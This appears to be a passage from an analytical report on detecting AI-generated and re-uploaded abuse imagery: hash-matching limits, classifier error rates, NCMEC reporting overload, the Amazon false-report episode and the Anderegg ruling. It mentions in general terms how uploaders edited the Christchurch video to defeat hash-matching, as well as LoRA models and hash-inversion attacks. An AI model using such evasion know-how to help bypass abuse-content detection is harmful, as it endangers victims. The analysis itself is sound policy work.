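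Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the forums were taking pictures down. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86% asked for sexual fakes. Most of these requests were for fakes of private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. These people now have a right to removal within 48 hours, but they can use it only if they discover the pictures exist.

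## Does hash-matching work when each item is new?

Hash-matching can stop millions of copies of an image, but only once someone has listed it. It recognises some altered copies and misses others. Generative AI makes unlisted images nearly free to produce, and finding them takes classifiers and human reviewers, both of which are less accurate or slower than hash-matching.

### The Christchurch video

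The best-documented test of hash-matching under pressure is the video of the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019. The gunman's Facebook livestream had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the original after about 4,000 views, according to the company's own account, Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. By then somebody on the anonymous message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

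In the first 24 hours, Facebook's software stopped more than 1.2 million copies at upload, and the company removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. The software therefore stopped roughly four in five of the copies Facebook found. Its true success rate was lower, because these figures leave out the copies Facebook missed.

Facebook found over 800 visually distinct variants, which Rosen attributes to two groups of people. A core group of "bad actors" worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection, which made it a volume attack. A much broader group caused incidental overload by making matching harder without meaning to. For instance, some people filmed a television with a phone and sent the clip to a friend. Websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors, and some people shared it to condemn the killer.

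Facebook did not publish how many copies came from each group, so the total of 1.5 million does not measure the attack. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* (2019) reports that some experts suspected a coordinated campaign explained the speed of the uploads. It presumes that people around the world with no connection to the gunman made the variants.

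Even with so many variants, Facebook removed an average of nearly 1,900 copies of each. Once it had listed a variant, its software could stop further copies automatically. Facebook also began matching soundtracks, which caught some videos whose pictures had changed too much to recognise.

YouTube added the video to its hash list at once and still fell behind. According to The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, the software recognised copies with simple changes but not the more heavily altered ones. Normally, a moderator watches each video the software flags before deciding whether to remove it. A few hours into the crisis, YouTube let the software remove everything it flagged without human review. Neal Mohan, then the chief product officer, also had the company disable searches for recent uploads, which made new copies harder to find. For many hours, people had been able to find the footage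 by searching for "New Zealand".

Mohan said in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019) that YouTube removed tens of thousands of versions of the shooting video. The company knew it would also remove legitimate news reports, and expected their publishers to appeal. YouTube thus avoided a backlog of reviews but accepted wrongful removals and a smaller number of appeals. It did not publish how many removals were mistaken, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was a good one. Ofcom has since proposed that companies prepare protocols for sudden surges of illegal content in a crisis, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

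### Missed copies and false matches

*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) tested several hashes on a million photographs to see how well a threshold ε on the distance between two hashes can separate altered copies from other pictures. One was PDQ, a 256-bit hash that Facebook released to the public. The PDQ hashes of two randomly chosen photographs differed in 128 bits on average, the number expected by chance. Compressing a photograph heavily changed only two or three bits of its hash on average.

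A gap that wide leaves plenty of room to set ε, but there are exceptions at both ends. Some simple edits left a photograph viewable but changed its hash almost as much as swapping in an unrelated picture would, so no useful threshold catches those copies. In about 50 million random pairs, the closest two photographs differed in only about ten bits, which would almost never happen if each bit were a coin toss. Those two may have been nearly identical shots, but an innocent picture can also happen to resemble a listed one.

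The number of false matches also depends on the length of the list. As an invented example, suppose two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching, and a site's list has a million entries. The site compares each upload with the whole list, so an innocent upload has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching something. With a billion uploads a day, the software wrongly flags about 1,000 files. If it also finds 500 true matches, only a third of its 1,500 flags are correct. Adding enough AI-generated images to make the list ten times as long would produce about ten times as many false flags.

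Now suppose the day's uploads include 600 copies of listed images. The middle row of the table is the case above, and the other rows show what a stricter or looser threshold might do. The last column assumes, as before, that a moderator can judge 200 items a day.

| Threshold | Copies found | Copies missed | False flags | Flags that are right | Moderators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 350 | 250 | 10 | 97% | 2 |
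| Middle | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 33% | 8 |
| Loose | 570 | 30 | 50,000 | 1% | 253 |

Loosening the threshold from the middle row to the loose one finds 70 more copies but requires 245 more moderators. During a flood of altered copies, an operator is under pressure to loosen the threshold just when its moderators have the least time to check the results. If nobody checks them, users may lose their accounts or be reported to the authorities by mistake.

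The usual estimate of the false positive rate for PhotoDNA, the Microsoft hash that many platforms use against CSAM, is far lower than one in a million. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) cites private tests that suggest a rate of about one in 50 billion when nobody is trying to fool the software. The imaginary site would see one false match every 50 days if that rate is per upload, but 20,000 a day if it is per comparison and the list has a million entries. Outsiders cannot check the private tests, so the figure deserves some caution.

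Companies report better results than those in the middle row. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects error rates for services in the European Union. Google's reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 automatic flags in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 (about 0.5%) in 2024. Meta gave a lower rate of 0.12% for 2024, but it counted only decisions it reversed after users appealed. That figure omits mistakes that users did not appeal and those where Meta wrongly rejected the appeal.

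Precision also depends on how common the prohibited material is. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items of CSAM among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, or 2.7 per million. At that rate, even if software made only one false match per million items, only about 73% of its matches would be correct. If true matches were ten times rarer, that share would fall to about 21%.

### What happens to a newly generated image

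A hash list can only include pictures that already exist, so a newly generated picture won't be on it. An image generator can produce a new picture of the same person in a similar scene to a listed one, and a viewer may see at once that the two are related. But a perceptual hash records the arrangement of light and dark, which will usually be quite different in the new picture. Loosening the match threshold doesn't help much, since the new picture's hash may be as far from the listed one as an unrelated photograph's is. A picture that the generator has only slightly edited may still match the original.

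A new image's hash can go on a list only after somebody has found the image and judged it illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and works to remove it, treats realistic AI-generated images like photographs. It adds them to its main hash list, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and keeps a separate list for cartoons and other non-photographic images.

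The benefit of listing an image depends on how often people share it. If people upload each image k times and the software stops every copy after the first, the list stops a share of

(k − 1)/k

of all uploads. With 1,900 copies per image, roughly the Christchurch ratio, that is more than 99.9%. With two copies it is half, and with one it is nothing. Real lists do worse, because copies spread before anyone finds the first one and because some copies differ too much to match.

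Hash lists remain useful because people keep sharing old material. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, says hashing became the main technology against CSAM because the same material is shared repeatedly. AI-generated images can circulate in the same way. The British government wants services to use hash-matching against re-uploads of known NCII, including deepfakes, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026). A hash list could greatly help a woman whose former partner has posted one fake picture of her on 40 sites. If he generates a different picture for each site, the list helps only against re-uploads of those 40 pictures.

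### Sharing one list between many platforms

When companies share hashes, a human decision about one version of an item can help other services block that version without having to discover it again. Large technology companies exchange hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Just Security reports that Facebook contributed nearly 1,000 versions of the Christchurch video to the forum's database. Copies moved between platforms, and some returned to Facebook in altered form after the company had largely cleared its own site.

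Companies had found Islamic State's propaganda easier to match. Its supporters made fewer versions, perhaps because the group wanted to control its brand. Rosen adds that mainstream news organisations did not rebroadcast the official videos and ordinary users rarely shared them. Mohan told KETR that the logos in the videos also helped YouTube find copies. A shared hash list works best when a publisher wants everyone to see the same video, and AI-generated abuse images often have no such publisher.

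Two services let victims add hashes of their pictures to a list themselves. StopNCII is for adults, and Take It Down, which predates the US law of almost the same name, is for people whose pictures date from before they turned 18. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes how Take It Down computes the hash on the victim's device and sends only the hash to a database. Participating platforms then check new uploads against the database. The victim doesn't have to show anyone the picture or wait for a stranger to post it. The service assures users that nobody can recreate a picture from its hash, but the paper studies attacks that try to do so.

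This privacy makes the list harder to check. The operator cannot tell whether a hash came from an intimate picture or a news photograph, so a malicious user could submit hashes of lawful images. One false entry could cause removals on every participating platform. A platform can catch the error at the first match only if it sends matches to a reviewer. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* notes that users of hash databases generally have to trust contents they may be unable to examine.

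British regulation is now pushing platforms towards shared lists. In its *Statement* (2026), published in May, Ofcom recommended that certain services match uploads against a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Ofcom says the evidence suggests that matching is effective against intimate images shared without consent. In September it opened an enforcement programme to examine the practices of services that pose particular risks. A shared list may be the only practical way for a small forum to benefit from thousands of decisions that its own volunteers could never make.

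### How many new abuse images are there?

Between January and June 2026, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports a 40% increase, but that figure compares six months with twelve. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to about 1,050.

These figures count the images that the IWF's analysts found, examined and judged to be illegal, not how many such images exist. The count can rise because offenders make more images, but also because analysts search harder or find one large collection. It misses images that people generate and keep to themselves. It also doesn't show the number of victims, because the same child may appear in many images, sometimes in a large set made by one creator.

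AI-generated images have also become harder to recognise. IWF analysts used to notice an overly polished look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit images that looked like ordinary photographs. If analysts mistake some of these for photographs, the count of AI-generated images will be too low. That would not affect removal in Britain, where a realistic fake and a photograph are equally illegal.

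AI-generated images were still a small part of the IWF's work in 2025. They made up 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images in its annual data, or 1%. That count is slightly higher than the one in the 2026 comparison. If the total stayed at the same level in early 2026, the AI-generated share would have risen to just under 3%. The IWF's figures therefore do not show AI-generated images overwhelming its analysts, though the number is growing fast enough that this could change within a few years.

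Videos have increased even faster. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 4,586 were images, which leaves 3,443 videos. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites an IWF figure of a 26,385% increase in AI-generated abuse videos since 2024, which implies that the IWF found about 13 that year. The rise is real and alarming, but a percentage increase calculated from so few videos is a poor basis for a forecast.

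Reports from children also increased. In the first half of 2026, children used Report Remove, a British service for removing explicit images of themselves from the internet, to report 420 images or sets of images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, these include other kinds of digital editing, so AI did not necessarily produce them all.

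Some of the people making these images want to make money. The IWF found subscription sites that let customers generate images of their choice from AI models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims. A business like that could produce a stream of images that aren't on a hash list, even if nobody planned to defeat the list. None of these figures suggests that the people making the images want to exhaust the analysts.

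### Can classifiers find what the lists miss?

A classifier can flag an image on its first appearance because it assesses the content rather than looking for a listed copy. But it must be very accurate to be useful on a large site. *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, puts the accuracy of machine-learning detection of CSAM at between 70% and 85%. If a classifier misjudged 15% of innocent files, a site with a billion uploads a day would get about 150 million false flags. To avoid this, an operator would act only on the images with the highest classifier scores, and would therefore miss many abusive images that score lower.

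*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* illustrates this trade-off with a system for finding abusive accounts. At a setting where 95% of its flags were correct, the system found only half of the abusive accounts. According to the paper, a classifier for child sexual abuse probably could not do as well.

Facebook's classifiers missed the Christchurch livestream. Rosen explained that the classifiers needed thousands of examples of such footage, which fortunately did not exist. Software sensitive enough to catch the attack might also have flagged thousands of livestreamed video games, and reviewers could then have missed a real shooting among them.

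That explanation dates from 2019, and general-purpose models can now try to recognize a new category of content without special training. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested ways to find pictures of children in training data, so that developers could remove them before training an image generator. One method combined LLaVA, a small model that can answer questions about pictures, with a search for child-related words in captions. It found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that did not, and only about 35% of the pictures it flagged showed a child.

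Those results imply that about one in six of the test pictures showed a child. If only one in 1,000 had, about 0.3% of the pictures the same method flagged would have shown one. The task was also easier than moderation, since the software only had to recognise a child, not abuse. A false flag in training data removes one harmless picture, but on a platform it may lead to an accusation against a user. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but their flags would also be less reliable when few pictures show a child.

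Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, uses AI to detect new CSAM and grooming, meaning attempts by adults to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. According to the European Commission, Yubo's moderators took no action on 20% of automatic flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024. The improvement is encouraging, and 13% is manageable if a person checks each flag, but it is about 24 times the error rate of Google's hash-matching in 2024. The comparison is rough because the services are very different and Yubo's figure includes grooming. Yubo's figures also exclude new images that its software failed to flag.

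Classifiers are less help with NCII. Software can recognise nudity, but an AI-generated picture is NCII only if it shows a real, identifiable person who did not consent. Mai and colleagues point out that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated face must resemble someone. Similarity scores can also differ from human judgement. A platform that receives a new picture therefore often has to wait for the victim to recognise herself.

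Another approach is to look for the model that makes the images. Many abusive images come from a general-purpose model combined with a LoRA, a small add-on file that anyone can train on a home computer with a few pictures of one person. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found about 35,000 LoRAs on public hosting sites capable of generating non-consensual images. A single decision to remove one of these files could prevent many future images.

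Platforms have no equivalent of a hash list for such models, and methods for recognising an altered copy of a model are still unreliable. One promising technique feeds random noise through a model and examines its internal activity. This can reveal, without generating an illegal picture, that someone has specialised the model for CSAM. The technique detects a category of content but cannot yet tell whether a model depicts a particular woman who has asked a site to remove it. The obvious check, running the model and comparing the results with her photograph, could create new intimate images of her.

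## What happens when abuse reports outnumber investigators?

American police investigate only a minority of the child abuse reports they receive, and they often cannot tell in advance which ones matter. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. The regional task forces that handle most of the American reports make about 12,600 arrests a year. Nearly all of this overload is unintentional and arises because companies send too many reports with too little information in them. Generative AI has so far added less to the load than headlines suggested, though it makes some cases harder to investigate and prosecute.

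### Why platforms report too much

A large platform risks a heavy fine if it knowingly fails to report CSAM, but faces no penalty for sending a useless report. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the Stanford interviews described in the first section, quotes an employee of a company that had only recently begun reporting: "It's best to over-report, that's what we think." The employee then asked the researchers if that was right.

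The law is also less strict about what a report contains than about whether a company files one. NCMEC's technical instructions require only the type of incident and its date and time. Police need far more than that, and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that they can do more with a report if it includes the uploader's IP address, the file and anything that helps locate the victim.

The government cannot easily fix this by telling companies what to send. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, doesn't apply to a company that searches its own servers voluntarily. If officials directed the search, a court might treat the company as their agent and exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Ackerman*, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a government body or agent, so NCMEC has to be careful too. Its staff told Grossman and colleagues that they explained the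 form to companies in training sessions but avoided putting guidelines in writing, because defence lawyers would use them in court. Platforms therefore didn't always know which information mattered. Many left the time zone blank, for example, although police need it to interpret the time of the incident.

*Ackerman* also made it harder for NCMEC to filter reports. NCMEC no longer opens a file before sending it to American police unless somebody at the platform has viewed it, though it can still open files that are going to police abroad. This is one reason detectives spend time on memes that technically count as CSAM. NCMEC can mark a meme as safe for police to ignore, but only if the platform has ticked a box to indicate that somebody viewed the file or that it is likely a meme.

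In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children as well as CSAM. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Reports of enticement more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 1.4 million.

Most of this growth probably reflects the new duty, since trafficking is unlikely to have increased twelvefold in two years. NCMEC thinks the new figure is closer to the true scale of the crime, so the Act may well have exposed abuse that platforms had not been reporting. It also gave police much more work. In 2024, NCMEC published guidelines to help platforms comply, which suggests that it has become less afraid of giving written advice.

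### What the 21.3 million reports contain

The number of reports is a poor measure of how much crime occurs or how much work investigators have. Hundreds of reports may concern one offender, and a single report may contain many files. Reports fell by 41% from 36.2 million in 2023 to 2025, but it is very unlikely that abuse fell nearly as much.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and that five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. Members of the public sent 170,193 reports, less than 1% of the total. About 77% of all reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% had an unknown origin. NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to a particular US state and flagged more than 53,000 worldwide as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

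NCMEC sorts reports into referrals, which have enough information for police to act on, and informational reports, which have too little information or concern an image that has gone viral. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the total number of reports, so NCMEC apparently counted some twice. Even so, the share of usable reports seems much higher than in 2022, when NCMEC considered 49% actionable.

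Over 10% of the companies' reports contained too little information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Zoom, Grindr and Elon Musk's X.AI, that had this problem in more than half their reports. Grindr, a social network for LGBTQ adults, sent 111,334 reports. The share that included a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, according to data NCMEC gave Senator Charles Grassley, as described by The Washington Times (2026). Grindr replied that it takes the prevention of CSAM very seriously and has a substantial moderation team.

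Some companies also reported the wrong things. NCMEC complained that TikTok reported pictures of adults and clothed children. Discord reported adult content and animal abuse, and often left out locations or account details. A detective can quickly close a report with no location, but when a report is more complete, the detective may have to open the file to learn that it shows an adult.

### How false alarms became a wave of AI-generated abuse

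In July 2025 the New York Times reported that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Its main evidence was NCMEC's count of AI-related reports from companies, which reached 485,000 in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports.

Six months later, Bloomberg found that Amazon's reports came from scanning material it planned to use for training AI models. Amazon's software had compared each file with a list of hashes of known CSAM, and none of the reports concerned AI-generated images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* traces how the misunderstanding spread from the Times to politicians.

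The cause was partly the design of NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single badly designed box labelled "Generative AI". Companies might tick it because a user made an abusive image, because a user asked for one and the software refused, or because they found an old abuse photograph in their training data. On the day of Bloomberg's article, Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports with the box ticked involved no AI-generated CSAM. The press release for a Senate bill had already cited the Times article as evidence that such material was proliferating.

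NCMEC replied that it was redesigning its systems to collect more detail, but that companies still decide what to send. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. Reports from Amazon AI Services had jumped from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day. Pfefferkorn asked why neither organisation had explained the increase sooner.

Even Bloomberg's correction overstated the reliability of Amazon's data. Amazon has since had people review all 1,098,047 reports from its training-data scans in 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and the company withdrew the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false positives. Amazon's false positives made up about 5% of all reports the CyberTipline received that year.

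Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing any CSAM. It scanned billions of files, and even if the total was only two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one file in 1,800. But CSAM was so rare in the files that nearly every flag was still wrong. A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, but Amazon also sent every match to NCMEC as suspected abuse before anyone had checked it.

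NCMEC has published a breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-linked reports from 2025.

| What the report concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| An AI connection of some kind, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and typing prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
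| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

These rounded figures leave about 70,000 reports unexplained. Users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM, probably the category most people had in mind when they read about a flood, account for fewer than one in 200 reports. NCMEC also counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That appears to be the sum of the rows for 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000, so most of those reports come from the vague category of altering files without a prompt. It is unclear how many users in that category obtained a new abusive image.

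Reports of people using AI in connection with child abuse have risen steeply, even excluding Amazon's. Companies other than Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025, more than in all of 2024, and about 400,000 over the whole year. Pfefferkorn wrote in January 2026 that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated CSAM, but it is still unknown how many new images these reports represent.

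Later headlines avoid the Amazon error, but their 2023 baseline is probably too low. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) compares that number with 4,700 in 2023, an 85-fold increase, and rightly warns that the number of reports is not the number of victims or images. However, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* notes that companies could not flag a file as AI-generated on the reporting form until October 2023, so the true increase is probably smaller.

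In August 2026, WGAU's *AI-generated child sex abuse reports surge in Georgia* (2026) reported an increase of more than 3,000% since 2023. Amazon's reports are unlikely to explain the increase, because they contained no locations that NCMEC could have used to send them to Georgia. But if only 9% of the 4,700 reports in 2023 concerned the United States, as with CyberTipline reports in general, the average state received eight or nine. A 3,000% increase from ten reports would bring the total to 310, which is serious for the children involved but a small part of what a state's police receive.

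### Meta's reports on trial

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in early 2026. Jurors heard that Meta had let adults groom children on its platforms while sending the authorities an overwhelming number of reports. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes the testimony of Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline. In 2023, McNulty had written to Meta that its reports lacked credibility with police.

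McNulty testified that Meta had kept reporting the same memes and viral images. When somebody hacked an account and used it for CSAM, Meta's report identified only the original owner, so investigators reached a dead end. About two-thirds of the country's police units for internet crimes against children declined Meta's tips at the time because the tips were so poor.

New Mexico officials called many of the tips "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, responded by blaming federal law for the over-reporting, according to Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*.

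Sinha's answer explains the number of reports better than their quality. A meme can be illegal CSAM even if people share it as a joke or in outrage, and a platform that finds one has to report it. But the law did not prevent Meta from marking it as a meme, and McNulty told the court that companies may choose what information to include. Still, Meta would have had little to gain from sending bad reports on purpose, and having an overwhelmed unit reject them is bad publicity, so the case looks like carelessness under legal pressure.

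McNulty said that reports had improved over the previous two years or so. In 2025, Meta sent nearly 11 million reports, more than half of the total. Police still closed 28% of the Facebook reports and 36% of the Instagram reports because those reports contained too little information to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times. Meta said it would continue to refine its reporting.

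### How detectives choose among reports

A task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 CyberTipline reports a year, or about eight every working day. Before anyone can investigate, the detective has to read each report, decide whether it describes a crime and work out who has jurisdiction, which can take several subpoenas. A local police officer told Grossman and colleagues that receiving 240 reports a year, all of them actionable, was overwhelming.

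Officers described choosing which reports to pursue as more of an art than a science. Many look first for names they recognise, such as registered sex offenders, or for people in positions of trust, such as teachers and firefighters. This works only if the report contains a real name. One interviewee suggested that police should perhaps start with strangers instead, because police already know something about the risk from a registered offender. Some forces also buy software that checks new reports against old ones for the same avatar or similar details.

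Many reports that seem minor now go uninvestigated, though such reports can lead to very serious cases. One officer said that many big cases came from reports of a single file with the lowest priority rating. Investigating one uploaded image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. A former police officer recalled that officers regularly investigated single images when there were fewer reports, and caught sophisticated offenders who had slipped up once.

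Overworked officers would like moderators to pass on hunches, for example that something about an account seems wrong. Platform employees disagree about whether moderators should do this. Officers also lose time to reports that will never lead to a prosecution, because many forces require at least some work on every report that NCMEC has not marked as informational. Officers complained in particular about pictures that obviously showed adults.

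If officers chose which reports to investigate at random, the share of abusers they found would equal the share of reports they investigated. The task forces helped conduct about 22 investigations in the 2024 fiscal year for every 100 reports they had received in 2023, so officers choosing at random would have missed nearly four out of five abusers. They surely do better than that, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody knows what they would find if they fully investigated every report.

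### How many cases police can investigate

The United States has 61 task forces for internet crimes against children, which coordinate nearly 5,500 police and prosecution agencies. OJJDP, the Justice Department office that funds them, reports their annual output on its page *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*. The periods in the table do not match exactly.

| Measure | Number | Period |
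|---|---|---|
| Reports that task forces received | 908,762 | 2023 |
| Of those, reports NCMEC considered actionable | 670,491 | 2023 |
| Investigations that task forces helped conduct | 203,467 | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Arrests | over 12,600 | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Reports that NCMEC traced to a US state | 1.9 million | 2025 |

Grossman and colleagues cite estimates that between 5% and 7.6% of the reports sent to task forces lead to an arrest. The lower figure comes from testimony to Congress and the higher one from a police officer. The official totals suggest a lower share. The 12,600 arrests equal about 1.4% of the 908,762 reports, and some of those arrests must have come from other kinds of investigation.

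The estimates may be right if several reports often lead to the same arrest. At 5%, about 45,000 reports would have contributed to arrests, or between three and four for each person arrested. The estimates may also describe only the reports that police investigate, since 12,600 arrests are 6.2% of 203,467 investigations. In either case, "one report in twenty leads to an arrest" does not mean that police arrest one suspect for every twenty reports.

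A low arrest rate isn't necessarily a sign of failure. Techdirt points out that some of the material is decades old and shows victims whom police identified long ago, and that police prioritize people who are abusing children directly. Some reports require help rather than an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in their state led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed with sexual images. Still, most people interviewed at Stanford thought police should make more arrests.

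Capacity has grown, but more slowly than the reports. According to Senator Cornyn, the task forces made about 123,790 arrests between 1998 and 2022, or around 5,000 a year. Their current rate is about two and a half times that. In those years they reviewed 1.4 million reports, fewer than NCMEC traced to US states in 2025 alone. Federal funding rose from $34.6 million in 2021 to $39.9 million in 2024. The 2024 funding comes to just under $200 per investigation, though states and cities also pay for much of the work. *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces*, a federal grant notice, capped each task force's 2025 award at about $1.04 million.

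WIBC reports that Indiana's task force grew from 470 to 520 officers in just over a year, and that its work over the past year led to nearly 500 arrests and the rescue of more than 120 children. That is about one arrest per officer, so 50 more officers would mean roughly 50 more arrests a year if that ratio held.

Hiring more detectives helps only if there are enough other people to do the rest of the work. One officer told the Stanford researchers that even ten copies of the same detective would need a team to carry out search warrants, interview people and examine phones and computers. The officer estimated that this work takes six months for one tip, not counting the time needed to identify victims, write reports and go to trial. In 2023 the Justice Department also blamed limited forensic resources for delays in these investigations.

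Police outside the United States have similar shortages and also find it harder to get further data from American platforms. They may have to translate reports from English, and privacy rules in some countries make it difficult to link an internet address to a person. British and Canadian databases alone held over 95 million files waiting for assessment, according to Senate testimony in Street Grace's *How You Can Respond to the Alarming Senate Hearing Testimony*. That is more than six times the number of files NCMEC labelled in 2025, though the backlog may include many duplicates.

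Reports also compete for investigators' time with cases that police could find themselves. The same witness said that in six months, investigators had identified more than 338,000 American internet addresses used to trade abuse images on file-sharing networks. One household may use several addresses, but even if only one in ten represented a separate offender, that would be nearly three times as many people as the task forces arrest in a year. Task forces would have more suspects than they could handle even without CyberTipline reports.

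### What AI-generated images add

AI-generated images are still a small part of NCMEC's work, as they are for the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. NCMEC identified about 158,000 AI-generated images and videos between 2023 and 2025. Even if its staff had labelled all of them in 2025, they would have made up about 1% of the files labelled that year. The reporting companies flagged just over 11,000 as AI-generated in the same three years, so police often have to rely on NCMEC's staff to identify AI-generated material.

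New images also reduce the benefit of hash-matching, which spares NCMEC's staff from labelling the same file twice. NCMEC reports that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos it received in 2025 were unique. If every file had been unique, staff would have had about twice as many images and more than three times as many videos to examine.

Police also have to find out whether the child in an image exists, because a real child may need rescuing. They cannot set a report aside just because the picture looks artificial. An AI-generated image can involve a real child, because offenders alter photographs of classmates or relatives and make new images of earlier victims. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and many of the offenders had direct access to the child. An offender might also edit a genuine photograph so that it looks computer-generated.

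Whether a suspect has committed a crime can also depend on whether the child is real. *United States v. Anderegg* began in October 2023, when Meta told the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM. The report was unusually helpful because it included messages in which the user explained how he had made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run at home. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and sending them to a minor. They conceded that the images did not show a real child.

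On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. Lee (2026) wrote for the court that Supreme Court precedent required this result. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish people for having obscene material in their own homes. It made an exception for CSAM in 1990, to protect the children in the pictures. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it held that this reasoning does not cover images made without real children.

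The government argued that technology had changed the situation because, if AI-generated images are indistinguishable from photographs, it will struggle to prove that any child is real, and police will waste limited time "searching for children who do not exist". In the full opinion, in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges treated the difficulty of telling the images apart as an argument the Supreme Court had already rejected in 2002, when it held that the government may not ban lawful speech because it resembles unlawful speech. They admitted to "some misgivings" about following that decision.

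Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They thought the burden on police might now be heavy enough to matter, but wrote that the record had too little evidence to decide. Their evidence of an "influx" of AI-generated images at the CyberTipline was mainly NCMEC statements from March 2024, when the latest annual count was 4,700 AI-linked reports. They also cited the New York Times article about a flood of images, but only for its description of how realistic the images had become. The argument may be stronger by the time another case reaches the Supreme Court, but its supporters will need better figures.

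Despite the ruling, Anderegg still faces the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. The decision does not protect altered pictures of real children, which the Supreme Court chose not to address in 2002. It matters most when police search a home, find realistic images and have no evidence that the suspect shared them or that the child is real. In the three states the court covers, prosecutors may then have to identify a child or prove a different offence.

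Another federal appeals court was less sympathetic to the defendant in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. It upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, holding that the Constitution does not protect obscenity whether the children in it are real or fictional. The two rulings are compatible, because receiving an image and keeping it at home are separate offences, but somebody who downloads an image has usually done both. In March, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In November, Calvert was still calling on the Court to clarify the law (2026, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*).

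### What a deliberate flood might do

There is no evidence that Amazon, Meta or any other large sender wanted to exhaust the police. This makes the present overload easier to reduce than an attack, because a careless company can change its practices after a complaint, while an attacker would ignore the complaint or fill in every field with convincing lies. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

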